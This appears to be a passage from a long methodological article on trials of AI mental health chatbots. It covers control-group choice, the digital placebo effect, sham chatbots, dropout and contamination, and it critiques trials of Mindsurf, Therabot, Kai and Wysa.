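| General-purpose chatbot | Everything that chatbots have in common | Below 1, possibly negative | Whether either chatbot is better than nothing |
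| Human help | Recovery, regression, surveys and much of the attention | Positive or negative | Whether either kind of help works, and at what cost |
| People's usual tools | Recovery, regression, surveys and whatever those tools provide | Depends on the tools | Which part of the assistant produced any gain |

Which estimate to use depends on the decision or claim it has to support. A health service that would otherwise offer patients nothing can reasonably use the 3-point estimate, because its patients would also benefit from attention and expectation. If the service could send everyone a leaflet for almost nothing, it needs the comparison with a leaflet. A company that says its therapy exercises work needs the comparison with a sham.

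A trial that uses only a demanding control can't measure how much people would have improved without treatment. Targeted Oncology (2026) reports a trial among breast cancer survivors with raised levels of distress, which compared an app-based treatment programme with educational material on a smartphone. The programme reduced anxiety, but not depression, more than the material did. Both groups improved by 0.60 to 1.24 standard deviations over twelve months, but we can't tell how much of that either one caused. Adding an untreated group solves this problem. In the example, a waiting-list group would improve by 3 points, a sham group by 5 and the assistant group by 6, so attention, novelty and expectation together account for 2 points and the assistant's own content for 1.

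### When the parts do not add up

Subtraction works only if each part contributes the same amount whatever else is present. Suppose the assistant's exercises help people who do them, and people who expect to benefit are more likely to do them. Improvement beyond natural recovery might then look like this:

| | Expects to benefit | Does not expect to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant with exercises | 3 points | 0.5 points |
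| Sham without exercises | 1 point | 0 points |

The exercises add 2 points for people with high expectations and half a point for the others. A trial with a convincing sham would measure a benefit of 2 points, and a trial among sceptics would measure half a point. Only a study that varied both the exercises and the expectations would show that the benefit of the exercises depends on expectations.

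Medicine has a partial version of this experiment. *Placebo, Nocebo, and Machine Learning* (Blease, 2025) describes how patients respond more strongly to a treatment when a clinician gives it openly than when they receive it without knowing. Expectation therefore matters even when the treatment works. To find out whether expectation also makes the treatment itself more effective, researchers would have to give an inert treatment openly and covertly as well.

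A waiting list causes a different problem, because it may make people worse. Someone who knows that an assistant will arrive in eight weeks may put off seeing a doctor or changing a habit, and someone who hoped to start at once may be disappointed. If waiting reduces the control group's improvement from 3 points to 2, the estimate rises from 3 to 4 although the assistant helps no more than before. Waiting could also make the estimate too low, if knowing that help is coming cheers people up. Comparing a waiting list with a group that gets the same surveys but no promise of an assistant would show which happens, provided that the lack of a promise doesn't disappoint people too.

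### The digital placebo effect

Torous and Firth used the term "digital placebo effect" in the title of a 2016 article in *The Lancet Psychiatry*. It means improvement that comes from expecting a digital product to help and from the ritual of using it, not from its specific content. Blease writes that features such as an app's design and ease of use are thought to shape these expectations. She argues that language models could strengthen them because their text is fluent, confident and often sounds empathetic, and because people tend to treat the model as if it were a person. She also expects a nocebo effect, in which distrust or a noticed error makes people feel worse. But she stresses that direct evidence on digital placebo and nocebo effects is still lacking.

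The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers told people that an AI was helping them when there was none. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) distinguish two designs. A placebo study compares a sham system with no system to measure the effect of believing that an AI is helping, while a placebo-controlled study compares a working system with a sham to remove that effect. They searched a large library of computing research and found only four placebo-controlled studies.

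Kosch and colleagues ran two online placebo studies with word puzzles. In the first, they analysed 255 people who solved the same 20 puzzles. One group heard that no assistant would help. Another heard that the system would adjust the difficulty to their mistakes, and a third that an AI would adjust it to their stress, which it would read from a webcam. The difficulty did not adjust in any group. People who believed in the error-based system expected to do better than the control group, and afterwards still thought they had. The webcam story did not reliably raise expectations. Accuracy was 71.1% with the error-based story, 67.6% with the webcam story and 70.6% with no story, and chance could explain the differences.

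The second experiment used the webcam story again, but each of the 75 people analysed did 40 puzzles with the sham AI and 40 without. They expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with it and 21.1 without it. They solved about 24 either way, and still rated their performance higher with the AI. People whose expectations rose most with the sham AI also tended to gain most in accuracy, which Kosch and colleagues read as a sign that belief can improve performance. Practice could produce the same pattern, because people who did the sham round second had more experience by then and could both expect to do better and actually do better.

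Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, tested whether a warning would remove the effect. They told 31 people that an AI system had improved earlier users' performance and lowered their stress, and told 33 others that it was unreliable and had done the opposite. Everyone then tried to identify letters flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, in 200 trials with the AI supposedly active and 200 with it switched off. Participants wore electrodes on their fingers to support the story that the AI was adapting the pace to their stress.

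Both groups expected to do better with the AI, including the people who had just read that it would harm their performance. On average they did very slightly better, responding in 604 milliseconds with the sham AI and 611 without it, and answering correctly 90.1% of the time compared with 89.4%. Practice made a bigger difference, as people were 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment than in the first.

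In an online follow-up, Kloft and colleagues required half of the 90 participants to answer questions about the negative description correctly before continuing. These participants no longer expected to get more letters right with the AI, but they still expected to be faster. A cautious sentence in a consent form therefore probably does not lower the assistant group's expectations to the control group's level.

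In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) asked 28 students to click on targets of different sizes and distances with an ordinary office mouse, 675 clicks each. In one round, the researchers made no claim about AI. In another, they told the students that predictive AI was correcting the cursor's path, and in a third that an AI was using signals from a sensor on their wrist. The students expected to do better in both AI rounds, but their speed and accuracy did not change, and neither did their ratings of workload or of how easy the mouse was to use. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed one as small as the 7 milliseconds in the letter task.

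All these experiments raised expectations, but only the letter task produced a measurable gain in performance, and it was tiny. The digital placebo effect is therefore fairly unlikely to distort outcomes such as errors or time to finish a task. It is more likely to distort people's ratings of their own performance, though the mouse study shows that higher expectations do not always carry over into later ratings. Trials of mental health assistants rely almost entirely on self-reports, but they last weeks rather than minutes and measure how people feel, so we cannot use these experiments to estimate how much expectation changes scores on a depression scale.

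*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023) varied only what people heard about a mental health chatbot before they used it. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 participants were told either that the chatbot had no motives, that it cared about their well-being, or that it would try to deceive them. They then used it for about half an hour. Of those told it cared, 88% believed this afterward, compared with 79% of those given the neutral description and 44% of those told it would deceive them who believed what they had heard. People told that the chatbot cared also rated its advice more highly.

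Half of the participants in each group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and half to ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. People who believed that the chatbot cared wrote more warmly, and the GPT-3 chatbot replied more warmly. Scientific American reports that ELIZA's conversations showed no such effect. Unlike a sugar pill, a language model can therefore change its output in response to what the user expects. In the table of parts, the warmer replies belong to both expectation and the assistant's own contribution, so subtraction cannot assign them to just one.

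### What a sham chatbot could be

A manufacturer can make a placebo pill by leaving out the drug and keeping the pill looking the same. With a language model, the conversation is the treatment, so researchers have to decide which part of it they think produces the benefit, remove that part, and keep the rest. The result then applies only to the part they removed.

One option for the control is an old rule-based chatbot. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists two trials that used ELIZA as the control for MYLO, a problem-solving chatbot for students. ELIZA lets users type out a worry in private, and some of that may help. But anyone used to current chatbots will quickly notice how primitive ELIZA is, which lowers expectations in the control group.

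The same language model with different instructions makes a more convincing sham. It could chat about everyday matters without using any therapeutic technique. But a model trained to be supportive may start giving advice when someone mentions a sleepless night. The sham then includes some of the technique being tested, and the estimated benefit comes out too small. Researchers can check for this by having raters score a sample of conversations for the technique without knowing which group each came from.

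Researchers can also remove one component at a time. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot with three groups. One received insights from a food diary as fixed template messages, another received the same insights reworded by a language model, and a third received the reworded messages plus nutritional counselling. All three groups logged their meals, used the chatbot several times a week and answered a weekly questionnaire, so attention and monitoring were similar. The difference between the first two groups therefore measures the effect of rewording, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of counselling. With 26 to 28 people per group, though, a comparison of final scores would reliably detect only differences of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more, and rewording is likely to have a much smaller effect.

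A sham assistant for people in distress still has to respond properly if someone in the control group writes about suicide, so a trial cannot use it to measure how much the real assistant helps in a crisis. Shams are mostly impractical at work. A programmer would notice within minutes that a sham coding assistant's suggestions were useless, so a realistic trial would compare the real assistant with the tools people already use and measure output instead of opinions.

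Whether a sham convinced people is something researchers have to measure. Suppose they ask everyone in a two-group trial whether they think they have the real assistant:

| Believe they have the real assistant | Assistant group | Sham group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing sham | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Unconvincing sham | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

The gap between the groups in how many people believe they have the real treatment matters more than the total. In the first row, most of the sham group wrongly believe they have it, so expectations are similar in the two groups and largely cancel. In the second row, people know which one they have, so the estimate includes much of the expectation effect that the sham should have removed.

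It is better to ask participants whether they think they have the real assistant after the first session or two, before anyone has had time to improve, and to ask then how much they expect to benefit. At the end of a trial, people who feel better will conclude that they had the real assistant, so if the product works, the sham will appear to have been unconvincing. Kloft and colleagues asked their participants whether they had believed in the AI only after revealing that there was none. Of 64 people, 27 said they had believed fully, 27 partly and 10 not at all. Some of the doubts may have arisen only after the reveal. The small speed gain did not depend on how much participants said they had believed, which is odd if belief caused it, but ten disbelievers are too few to settle whether it did.

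It is tempting to analyse only the people who believed in the sham, but that repeats the mistake of the per-protocol analysis.

### Dropout depends on the control

The choice of control also affects how many people drop out. People on a waiting list have little to do and get the app at the end, while people in the app group have to use it and may not like it. In their review of smartphone trials, Linardon and Fuller-Tyszkiewicz found that the odds of dropping out were 1.87 times as high in app groups as in passive control groups (confidence interval 1.45 to 2.41). Compared with active controls, the odds were 1.13 times as high, and the confidence interval (0.91 to 1.42) included no difference.

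If 25% of an app group drops out, an odds ratio of 1.87 means that about 15% of a passive control group drops out, and an odds ratio of 1.13 means that about 23% of an active control group does. The 10-point gap with the passive group is nearly twice what the What Works Clearinghouse's cautious limits allow, but the 2-point gap with the active group is well within them.

The chatbot trials that Jabir and colleagues pooled show the same pattern. Among those lasting up to eight weeks, the odds ratio for dropping out (again mislabelled as a log odds ratio) was 1.52 against waiting lists and 0.96 against active controls, compared with 1.22 for all controls together. The split is slightly imprecise, because in two of the 15 trials they class as having active controls, the control group only rated their symptoms, which is a passive control as defined here.

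A 2025 review in *JAMA Psychiatry* covered 79 trials of apps for depression and anxiety. HCPLive's *Mental Health Apps Gain High Uptake but Struggle With Adherence, Retention* (2025) reports that people with an app were 1.49 times as likely to drop out as people on a waiting list, while dropout did not differ meaningfully between apps and active or placebo controls. A waiting list therefore tends to make dropout unequal. But the prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new trial would fall, runs from 0.34 to 6.48, so the average is almost useless for forecasting a particular trial.

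These figures come from comparing different trials, and trials with active controls may also differ in length, payment or participants. More people drop out of an active control group, which partly balances the dropout from the app group and makes bias less likely, but also leaves more answers missing. With 25% of the app group missing, worst-case bounds on a yes-or-no outcome would be about 40 percentage points wide with the passive control above and about 48 with the active one.

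### How pooled effects change with the control

Measured effects on symptoms also shrink when the control group receives more. *Current evidence on the efficacy of mental health smartphone apps* (Linardon, Torous and colleagues, 2024) pooled 176 randomised trials and found that apps reduced symptoms of depression by 0.28 standard deviations and of generalised anxiety by 0.26 compared with control groups of all kinds. These effects are small, with about one extra person benefiting for every 12 who get an app. *Apps for depression and anxiety*, The Mental Elf's summary of the analysis, reports that effects were larger against inactive controls than against placebo or usual care, and interprets this as evidence of a digital placebo effect.

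That reading is plausible, but so are others. Waiting lists may make people worse, and uneven dropout may make the app look more effective than it is. Teams that choose a waiting list may also run smaller or less careful trials. Linardon and colleagues tested the type of control without adjusting for other differences between trials.

The pooled effect depends on which controls researchers chose, and weak controls are common. *Identifying what works in mental health apps*, a later analysis of 169 trials, included 167 comparison groups, of which 60 were waiting lists, 20 got no intervention and 23 got usual care. If the next hundred trials all used sham apps, the pooled effect would probably fall even if no app had become less effective.

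Shao and colleagues separated the types of control in their October 2026 analysis of chatbots for university students. Negative figures mean fewer symptoms in the chatbot group.

| Comparison | Outcome | Trials | Effect in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive or low-intensity control | Depression | 3 | −0.41 | −0.56 to −0.27 |
| Inactive or low-intensity control | Anxiety | 4 | −0.44 | −0.60 to −0.27 |
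| Another chatbot (ELIZA) | Depression | 2 | +0.17 | −0.58 to +0.91 |
| Another chatbot (ELIZA) | Anxiety | 2 | +0.19 | −0.56 to +0.94 |

The table does not show that the benefit disappears once the control group has something to talk to. The estimate for depression against ELIZA comes from two small trials, and its interval includes both −0.41, the full benefit found against inactive controls, and a large disadvantage. Those trials, published in 2014 and 2018, tested MYLO, a rule-based system, whereas the three depression trials in the first row compared other chatbots, one of them a generative language model, with a waiting list. The estimates of −0.41 and +0.17 therefore come from comparisons that differ in both the chatbot and the control.

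Shao and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low for inactive controls and very low for chatbot controls. They note that the gains over a waiting list may include the effects of attention, hope, novelty, expectancy and closer monitoring. To find out how much each control removes, researchers would have to compare the same chatbot with both a waiting list and a sham in one trial. A few student trials have come close, including a Japanese one with both a chat-only group and a waiting list. The pooled analysis used only that trial's comparison with the waiting list.

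### Contamination

All of these controls assume that people get what the researchers gave them. Anyone with a phone can now open a chatbot, and when people in the control group do so, trialists call it contamination. Suppose that using AI improves an outcome by 0.3 standard deviations, that 90% of the assistant group uses it, and that 50% of the control group does too. Then

intention-to-treat effect = (0.9 − 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.12 standard deviations

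When people in the control group also use AI, the measured difference falls from 0.27 to 0.12, even though the assistant is as good as before. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial would then need about 1,090 people per group instead of about 215.

Contamination also makes trials from different years hard to compare. If 10% of the control group had used AI, the same assistant would have shown an effect of 0.24. A product can therefore appear to lose half its benefit between two otherwise identical trials only because more of the second control group used AI.

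Dividing by the difference in use, as in the formula for the effect of use, recovers 0.12 ÷ 0.4 = 0.3. But contamination makes the divisor smaller, so any effect that assignment has other than through use biases the result more. If reminders from the research team add 0.04 to the assistant group's average, the result becomes 0.16 ÷ 0.4 = 0.4. The result also leaves out the half who would have used AI anyway, and they may benefit most from it.

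Dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in usage doesn't work when the control group uses a different AI. Suppose 90% of the treatment group use the assistant under test, which improves the outcome by 0.3, and 50% of the control group use other chatbots, which improve it by 0.2. The difference between the groups is 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.17. Dividing by 0.4, the difference in usage, gives 0.43, which is more than either product achieves. If the other chatbots improve the outcome by 0.4 instead, the difference between the groups is 0.07 and the division gives 0.18, which is less than either product achieves.

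Usage logs from the assistant under test don't contain this information, because they don't cover other products. Researchers have to ask both groups which AI tools they used, how often and for what. People may not report all of their use, especially if researchers told them not to use any. A ban can also keep people from joining the trial, as it did with the software developers who would not work without AI.

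Whether contamination is an error depends on the estimand. Someone who wants to know what AI does for people compared with no AI has to correct for it, and the correction is fragile. For a health service whose patients already have chatbots on their phones, the uncorrected 0.12 is the right figure rather than the corrected 0.3, because the service would be adding its own assistant to what patients use now.

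## Trials against a waiting list or no treatment

Many trials of mental health assistants give one group the assistant at once and make the other group wait for it. With this design, the estimated benefit includes the effects of attention and expectation, and dropout tends to differ between the groups. Careful follow-up can do a lot about the dropout, but it does not remove the effects of attention and expectation. Recent trials have varied widely in how much they do to address dropout.

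### Mindsurf in Mexico

The fullest evidence comes from a trial of Mindsurf that Angelucci and colleagues ran in Mexico from April to December 2025. Mindsurf is a commercial app with a mood diary, guided exercises, self-assessments and an AI agent. The agent draws on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The researchers recruited women aged 18 to 50 through Facebook and Instagram, and required a score of at least 3 out of 12 on a short distress questionnaire.

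The researchers found 2,923 eligible women and asked them to complete a longer survey two days later, which 2,184 did. They then asked these women to sign a pledge to take part, and 1,964 did. They randomised only the women who signed, giving 983 immediate access and 981 access after six months. Every participant received $15.

The survey and the pledge removed a third of the eligible women, but this happened before random assignment, so it could not make the two groups differ. If these women had dropped out after assignment instead, more might have left one group than the other. However, the results apply only to women who will fill in a survey and sign a pledge. These women were almost identical to the full eligible group on the traits measured at the first screening, including distress and conscientiousness, but they may differ in unmeasured ways.

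Few women stopped answering surveys, while most of them stopped using the app.

| | 1 month | 2 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| App group using the app that week | 56% | 36% | 10% |
| Women completing the survey | 95% | 94% | 82% |
| Intention-to-treat effect on mental health (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Gap among missing women that would cancel the effect (standard deviations) | more than 4 | more than 4 | 1.1 |

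Completion rates differed between the groups by less than 2 points at every survey. Access to Mindsurf improved an index of depression, anxiety, stress and well-being by an average of 0.29 standard deviations over the three surveys. Depression scores improved by an average of 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 24. Half of the app group's answers indicated at least moderate depression, compared with 62% in the control group.

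The last row of the table is a tipping point calculated from the published figures. At six months, 82% of the women answered, and among them the app group was 0.25 standard deviations better off. For the average effect over all the women to be zero, the app group would have to be worse off among the missing 18% by (0.82 × 0.25) ÷ 0.18, or about 1.1 standard deviations, which is more than four times the benefit among those who answered. If the app made no difference to the missing women, the six-month effect would be 0.20. Dropout therefore can't explain the survey results, though it could have inflated the last one a little.

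Use fell much faster, from 82% of the app group in the first week to 10% in week 26, and total use averaged about four hours. To test whether the drop in use mattered, Angelucci and colleagues randomised the app group again after three months. Half kept the full app for another three months and the rest kept only the mood diary. The women with longer access used Mindsurf for 68 more minutes, but their mental health was no better at six months. The difference was −0.03 standard deviations, and the margin of error rules out a gain of more than about 0.1, so any effect of Mindsurf came mostly in the first three months.

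The trial's analysis plan also called for estimating the effect of using the app, and defined a user as someone who spent at least 20 minutes a week on it. Angelucci and colleagues abandoned that definition because women who used the app less also seemed to benefit. A benefit to them would violate the exclusion restriction, because assignment would have affected people counted as non-users. They instead counted everyone who downloaded the app as a user, which gave an effect of 0.33 standard deviations. If only 30% of the women had passed the 20-minute mark, dividing the same intention-to-treat effect by 0.3 would have given almost 1 standard deviation.

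### The weekly mood messages

Between surveys, the researchers messaged every woman weekly on WhatsApp to ask how she felt, and she replied with a happy, neutral or sad emoji. Women in the app group were 10 percentage points more likely to choose the happy emoji in the first week and about 20 points more likely in weeks 4 to 6. The gap then narrowed but remained statistically significant.

Dropout was a problem in this trial. The response rate fell from 87% in the first week to 75% in the last, and non-response was 9 percentage points higher in the app group. Poorer women skipped more messages than better-off women in the control group, but not in the app group. Distress at the start did not predict who stopped replying. The analysis plan called for reweighting the answers if the groups became unbalanced. Angelucci and colleagues did this and found little change, but published Lee bounds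 instead because they are more cautious.

Angelucci and colleagues plot the bounds for each week, and a rough calculation shows how wide such bounds are. An average response rate of 78% and a 9-point gap mean that about 82.5% of the control group and 73.5% of the app group replied. Lee bounds discard the excess, which is 11% of the control group's replies. If 40% of the control replies and 60% of the app replies were happy, the measured effect would be 20 points. If every discarded reply was happy, the control figure falls to 33% and the effect rises to 27 points. If none was, the control figure rises to 45% and the effect falls to 15 points. The lower bound would fall below zero only if the measured gap were less than about 5 points, so the bounds matter most late in the trial, when the effect had shrunk. Angelucci and colleagues narrow the range somewhat by calculating it separately for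 groups of women of similar age and initial distress.

The bounds assume that assignment to the app did not make some women more likely to reply and others less likely. That is plausible but not certain. Some women may have ignored the messages because they were already logging their mood in the app, while others may have replied because the app had got them into the habit. The surveys are better evidence because nearly equal numbers answered them in both groups.

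### Answers given to please

Almost every outcome in the trial is a woman's own report of how she feels or what she does. Someone given a free app may report feeling better out of gratitude, or because she guesses that the researchers hope she will. Economists call this an experimenter demand effect, and Angelucci and colleagues looked for it in several ways.

The trial included some outcomes that are harder to bias. The app group slept about 10 minutes longer per night, which the researchers calculated from the times the women said they went to bed and got up. The women also did two timed tasks for the chance of a prize. In one, they named the colours of emotionally charged and neutral words, and the app group was about 25 milliseconds faster on the emotional words after one month but not at the later surveys. In the other, they counted zeros in a grid, and the groups never differed. These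 tasks are the only outcomes that don't depend on the women's own accounts, and they show almost no benefit. This is weak evidence against the app, because a woman can feel much less depressed without doing better on these tasks.

The women had also answered questions at the start that measure how much a person likes to present herself well. The benefit was smaller among those who scored high (0.22 standard deviations) than among the others (0.32), the opposite of what we would expect if a wish to please had produced it. Women in both groups also rated the value of their own contribution to the research the same, at about 8.5 out of 10, so the app group did not simply feel more appreciated.

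The researchers ran the most direct test at the end of the last survey. They told a random fifth of the women that they expected the app to improve well-being, then asked everyone some of the questions again. If the women wanted to please, those in the app group who had just heard this should have reported less distress. Instead, their scores moved 0.17 points towards more distress relative to the control group. But the margin of error runs from 0.50 points towards less distress to 0.84 towards more, and the app's benefit on this 12-point questionnaire was only 0.55 points. The test could therefore have missed a bias almost as large as the benefit. It is more persuasive together with the questionnaire result than on its own.

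None of these checks touches the digital placebo effect, because a woman who feels better from expecting to feel better is answering honestly.

### What the delayed-access control leaves open

The control group improved while it waited. Its average score on a well-being scale from 0 to 100 rose from 31 at the start to 34 after a month and 38 after six months. The app group's average rose from 31 to about 43. Roughly 60% of the app group's gain would therefore have happened without the app, but a study of that group alone would have attributed the whole gain to Mindsurf.

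Disappointment at having to wait is also less likely to have created the effect. The advertisements described a university study of emotional well-being and did not mention an app, so the women assigned to wait were probably less hopeful of getting one than people who answer an advertisement for a chatbot. Waiting may still have slowed their recovery, and the trial had no surveys-only group to test this.

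In a typical month, 15% of the control group also saw a psychologist or therapist, and the share in the app group was 5 points higher. Angelucci and colleagues estimate that this extra therapy explains at most 5% of the benefit. They don't report how many control women talked to general-purpose chatbots, so we can't tell how much contamination lowered the estimate.

The control group received the app after six months, so the trial cannot show whether the benefit lasted a year. The most important open question is what produced the benefit. Before seeing the results, 25 specialists predicted its size, and their median prediction was an effect of 0.13 standard deviations after three weeks. The trial found 0.30 after a month. Mindsurf's exercises may work much better than specialists thought, or getting a new app, a daily activity and a reason for hope may explain a good part of the gap. The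 trial needed a comparison group with another app or activity to tell these explanations apart.

### Therabot

A team led by Nicholas Jacobson tested Therabot, a chatbot it had built on a large language model, on 210 American adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. The team gave 106 of them the chatbot and put 104 on a waiting list. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports the results from a 2025 paper. After four weeks, scores on a 27-point depression scale had fallen by an average of 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 on the waiting list. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.93 and 4.22.

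The gap of about 3.5 points is more than twice Mindsurf's, on a scale that is only slightly longer. As in Mexico, though, much of the improvement happened without the assistant. The waiting-list group improved 43% as much as the Therabot group after four weeks and 53% as much after eight.

Seven people left the study in eight weeks, about 3%, compared with roughly 22% of the chatbot groups in Jabir and colleagues' review. The Mental Elf does not report how many left each group or how the researchers handled their missing outcomes, but with so few it hardly matters. The trial had 142 participants with depression, about 71 in each group. If all seven missing people had been in the Therabot half and had each become 5 points worse, the average improvement there would fall from 6.1 points to 5.0, and the gap between the groups would still be 2.4 points.

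The low dropout is probably partly due to conditions that ordinary users don't get. According to CTBH, a research centre for technology in behavioural health, the trial sent participants daily prompts to use Therabot for the first four weeks. In that time, they spent an average of more than six hours with it, compared with four hours over half a year for Mindsurf's users. Staff also read the chatbot's messages after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct a bad reply, for example when the chatbot gave medical advice. The trial therefore measured the effect of access to a chatbot with reminders and human supervision.

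Jacobson says in The Dartmouth's *Q&A with professor Nicholas Jacobson* (2025) that people on the waiting list were free to try other forms of therapy, and about 27% of all participants were already receiving some treatment. Participants knew which group they were in, and all had answered an advertisement because they wanted help. The researchers tried to keep in touch with both groups equally, which reduces one difference, but only one group had a chatbot to use while the other waited. CTBH's summary calls for an active control in the next trial.

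### Kai

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial among 995 Israeli university students with psychological distress. For 12 weeks, 336 of them used Kai, a chatbot that works through ordinary messaging apps, while 331 attended group therapy in person and 328 were on a waiting list. The Kai group ended 2.15 points better than the waiting list on an anxiety scale from 0 to 21 (confidence interval 1.65 to 2.65) and 1.99 points better on the depression scale. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups.

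A gap of 2.15 points can mean that Kai users improved by about two points, or that they improved less and the waiting-list group got worse. Shoshani and colleagues' abstract gives the gap but not each group's scores, so it does not show which happened. If, for example, both groups started at the same level and the Kai group improved by one point, the waiting-list group would have become about 1.15 points more anxious, which is more than half of the gap.

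People on a waiting list can get worse for several reasons, which affect how to interpret the result. The trial ran from April to October 2025, which included exams and the war between Israel and Iran in June. If anxiety rose generally, all three groups would have been affected and the comparison would still be fair, but Kai would mainly have kept students from becoming more anxious instead of relieving the anxiety they started with. Being told to wait might also have upset people, in which case part of the gap is harm caused by the trial. Or the calmer students on the waiting list might have stopped answering, which would make the group look more anxious than it was.

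The group therapy result is also odd. The Kai group was 2.17 points less anxious than the therapy group and 2.15 points less anxious than the waiting list, so therapy apparently did not reduce anxiety compared with waiting. It did raise well-being by a little over 3 points out of 100. Group therapy normally helps with anxiety, so either these sessions were unusually ineffective or too few students attended them. The Kai group's lower anxiety is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot can match a good therapist.

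Dropout is the biggest uncertainty in the trial by Shoshani and colleagues. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, which appears to analyse the same trial, reports that 629 of 977 randomised students (64%) completed the assessment three months after treatment ended. Shoshani and colleagues report 18 more students randomised, with seven, seven and four more in the three groups. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* lists attrition at follow-up among the trial's limitations.

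Shoshani and colleagues state that the analysis included all 995 students and followed the intention-to-treat principle. The abstract does not report how many students dropped out of each group or how the analysis handled missing answers. Readers need both, because the intention-to-treat principle does not specify how to handle missing answers.

Suppose the gap at follow-up was still 2.15 points among the students who answered, and each group had lost 36%. If Kai made no difference to the students who left, the gap for everyone would be 1.4 points. It would vanish if the missing Kai users were 3.9 points more anxious than the missing controls, but that is 0.8 standard deviations and unlikely. A smaller difference could still shrink the estimate considerably if calm students left the waiting list and disappointed ones left Kai.

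The students had a reason to stay that ordinary users lack. The trial's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion compared to traditional therapeutic approaches*, states that they earned course credit for taking part. According to the university's press release on EurekAlert!, Kai also had a human support team available at all hours, which the software alerted when a user seemed to be in acute distress.

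### Wysa in the NHS

Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, tried to test the chatbot Wysa on patients waiting for talking therapy at a National Health Service trust in London. Approvals took longer than planned and the funding had a fixed end date, so recruitment lasted four and a half months instead of seven. The researchers screened 2,161 patients, invited 625 and obtained consent from 99. They randomised 76 in a 2:1 ratio to Wysa or a control group, and lost 30 before the final questionnaire, leaving 30 in the Wysa group and 16 in the control group.

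Average depression scores fell by 2.62 points in the Wysa group and by 2.59 in the control group. After adjustment for starting scores, the Wysa group ended 0.28 points worse, with a confidence interval from 2.82 points better to 3.37 points worse. Meinert and colleagues had decided beforehand that a difference of 2 points would matter to patients. The trial was far too small to show that Wysa had no effect, because the interval includes a 2-point benefit, a 2-point harm, and the 1.6-point benefit found for Mindsurf on a similar scale.

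The researchers testing Wysa calculated that they needed 393 people to detect a 2-point difference reliably, and they planned to recruit 480 to allow for dropout. With 46 people, only a difference of more than about 3 points would have been statistically significant. If Wysa truly lowered scores by 2 points, a trial of this size would have missed that effect about three times in four.

The averages are hard to interpret for two other reasons. First, patients in both groups started their NHS therapy during the trial and had almost six sessions on average, so the comparison estimates what Wysa adds to therapy, which is probably less than it would add for patients without therapy. Second, the two groups were no longer alike by the end. Wysa patients had been on the waiting list for 87 days on average and control patients for 43. Seven of the 30 Wysa patients were in a severe or very severe category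 of need, but none of the 16 control patients were. Chance alone can produce such differences in small groups, and the loss of 39% of the participants may have added to them.

Meinert and colleagues had planned to impute the missing answers, but their statistician advised against it with so few people, so they analysed only those who answered. They concluded that the study provides no evidence that Wysa treats depression, possibly because the sample was too small. That is accurate, but could easily be misquoted as evidence that Wysa doesn't work.

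*Anna vs. Judith* randomised 102 adults with social anxiety disorder to one of two AI therapies on a smartphone or to a waiting list for four weeks. Both therapy groups improved by more than 0.7 standard deviations, but the waiting list improved by 0.54. Neither therapy was significantly better than waiting at the end of treatment, with estimated advantages of 0.43 and 0.18 standard deviations. A trial with 34 people per group can reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. A month later, one of the therapies was significantly ahead.

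In a small trial, a few dropouts can also change the result. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* compared an AI therapist, a human peer counsellor and no treatment. Three people dropped out. When the researchers counted everyone as assigned, neither therapy was significantly better than no treatment. The peer counsellor was significantly better (p = 0.009) when they counted only people who completed the study. The peer counsellor group improved by an average of 3.96 points among completers and 3.57 among everyone, about the difference you would get by counting one person in ten as unchanged. The researchers rightly treat the analysis of everyone as their main finding.

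### Pooling the trials

*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 14 randomised trials of generative chatbots, including Therabot. The average benefit was 0.30 standard deviations, almost identical to Mindsurf's, but the confidence interval runs from 0.004 to 0.59. The prediction interval for a new trial runs from −0.85 to 1.67, which ranges from serious harm to a very large benefit. The paper gives the total number of participants as 6,314, but the 14 sample sizes it lists add up to 2,375, so the larger figure probably counts people again for each outcome or comparison.

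Of the 44 pooled results, 16 come from comparisons with people who got nothing and 28 from comparisons with something else, which in this analysis includes routine care. Effects were 0.20 standard deviations larger when the control group got nothing. The margin of error is so wide that the true difference could be zero or very large, so the finding that the type of control did not matter is weakly supported.

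Zhang and colleagues rate five of the 14 trials as having a high risk of bias and have some concerns about the other nine. They also warn about trials in which dropout differed between the groups by more than 15 percentage points, a threshold they attribute to the What Works Clearinghouse. The difference was much larger in two trials. It was 34 points in a Hong Kong trial that compared a chatbot with a nurse hotline, and 24 points in *Mental Health Chatbot for Young Adults With Depressive Symptoms* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which tested the chatbot XiaoE.

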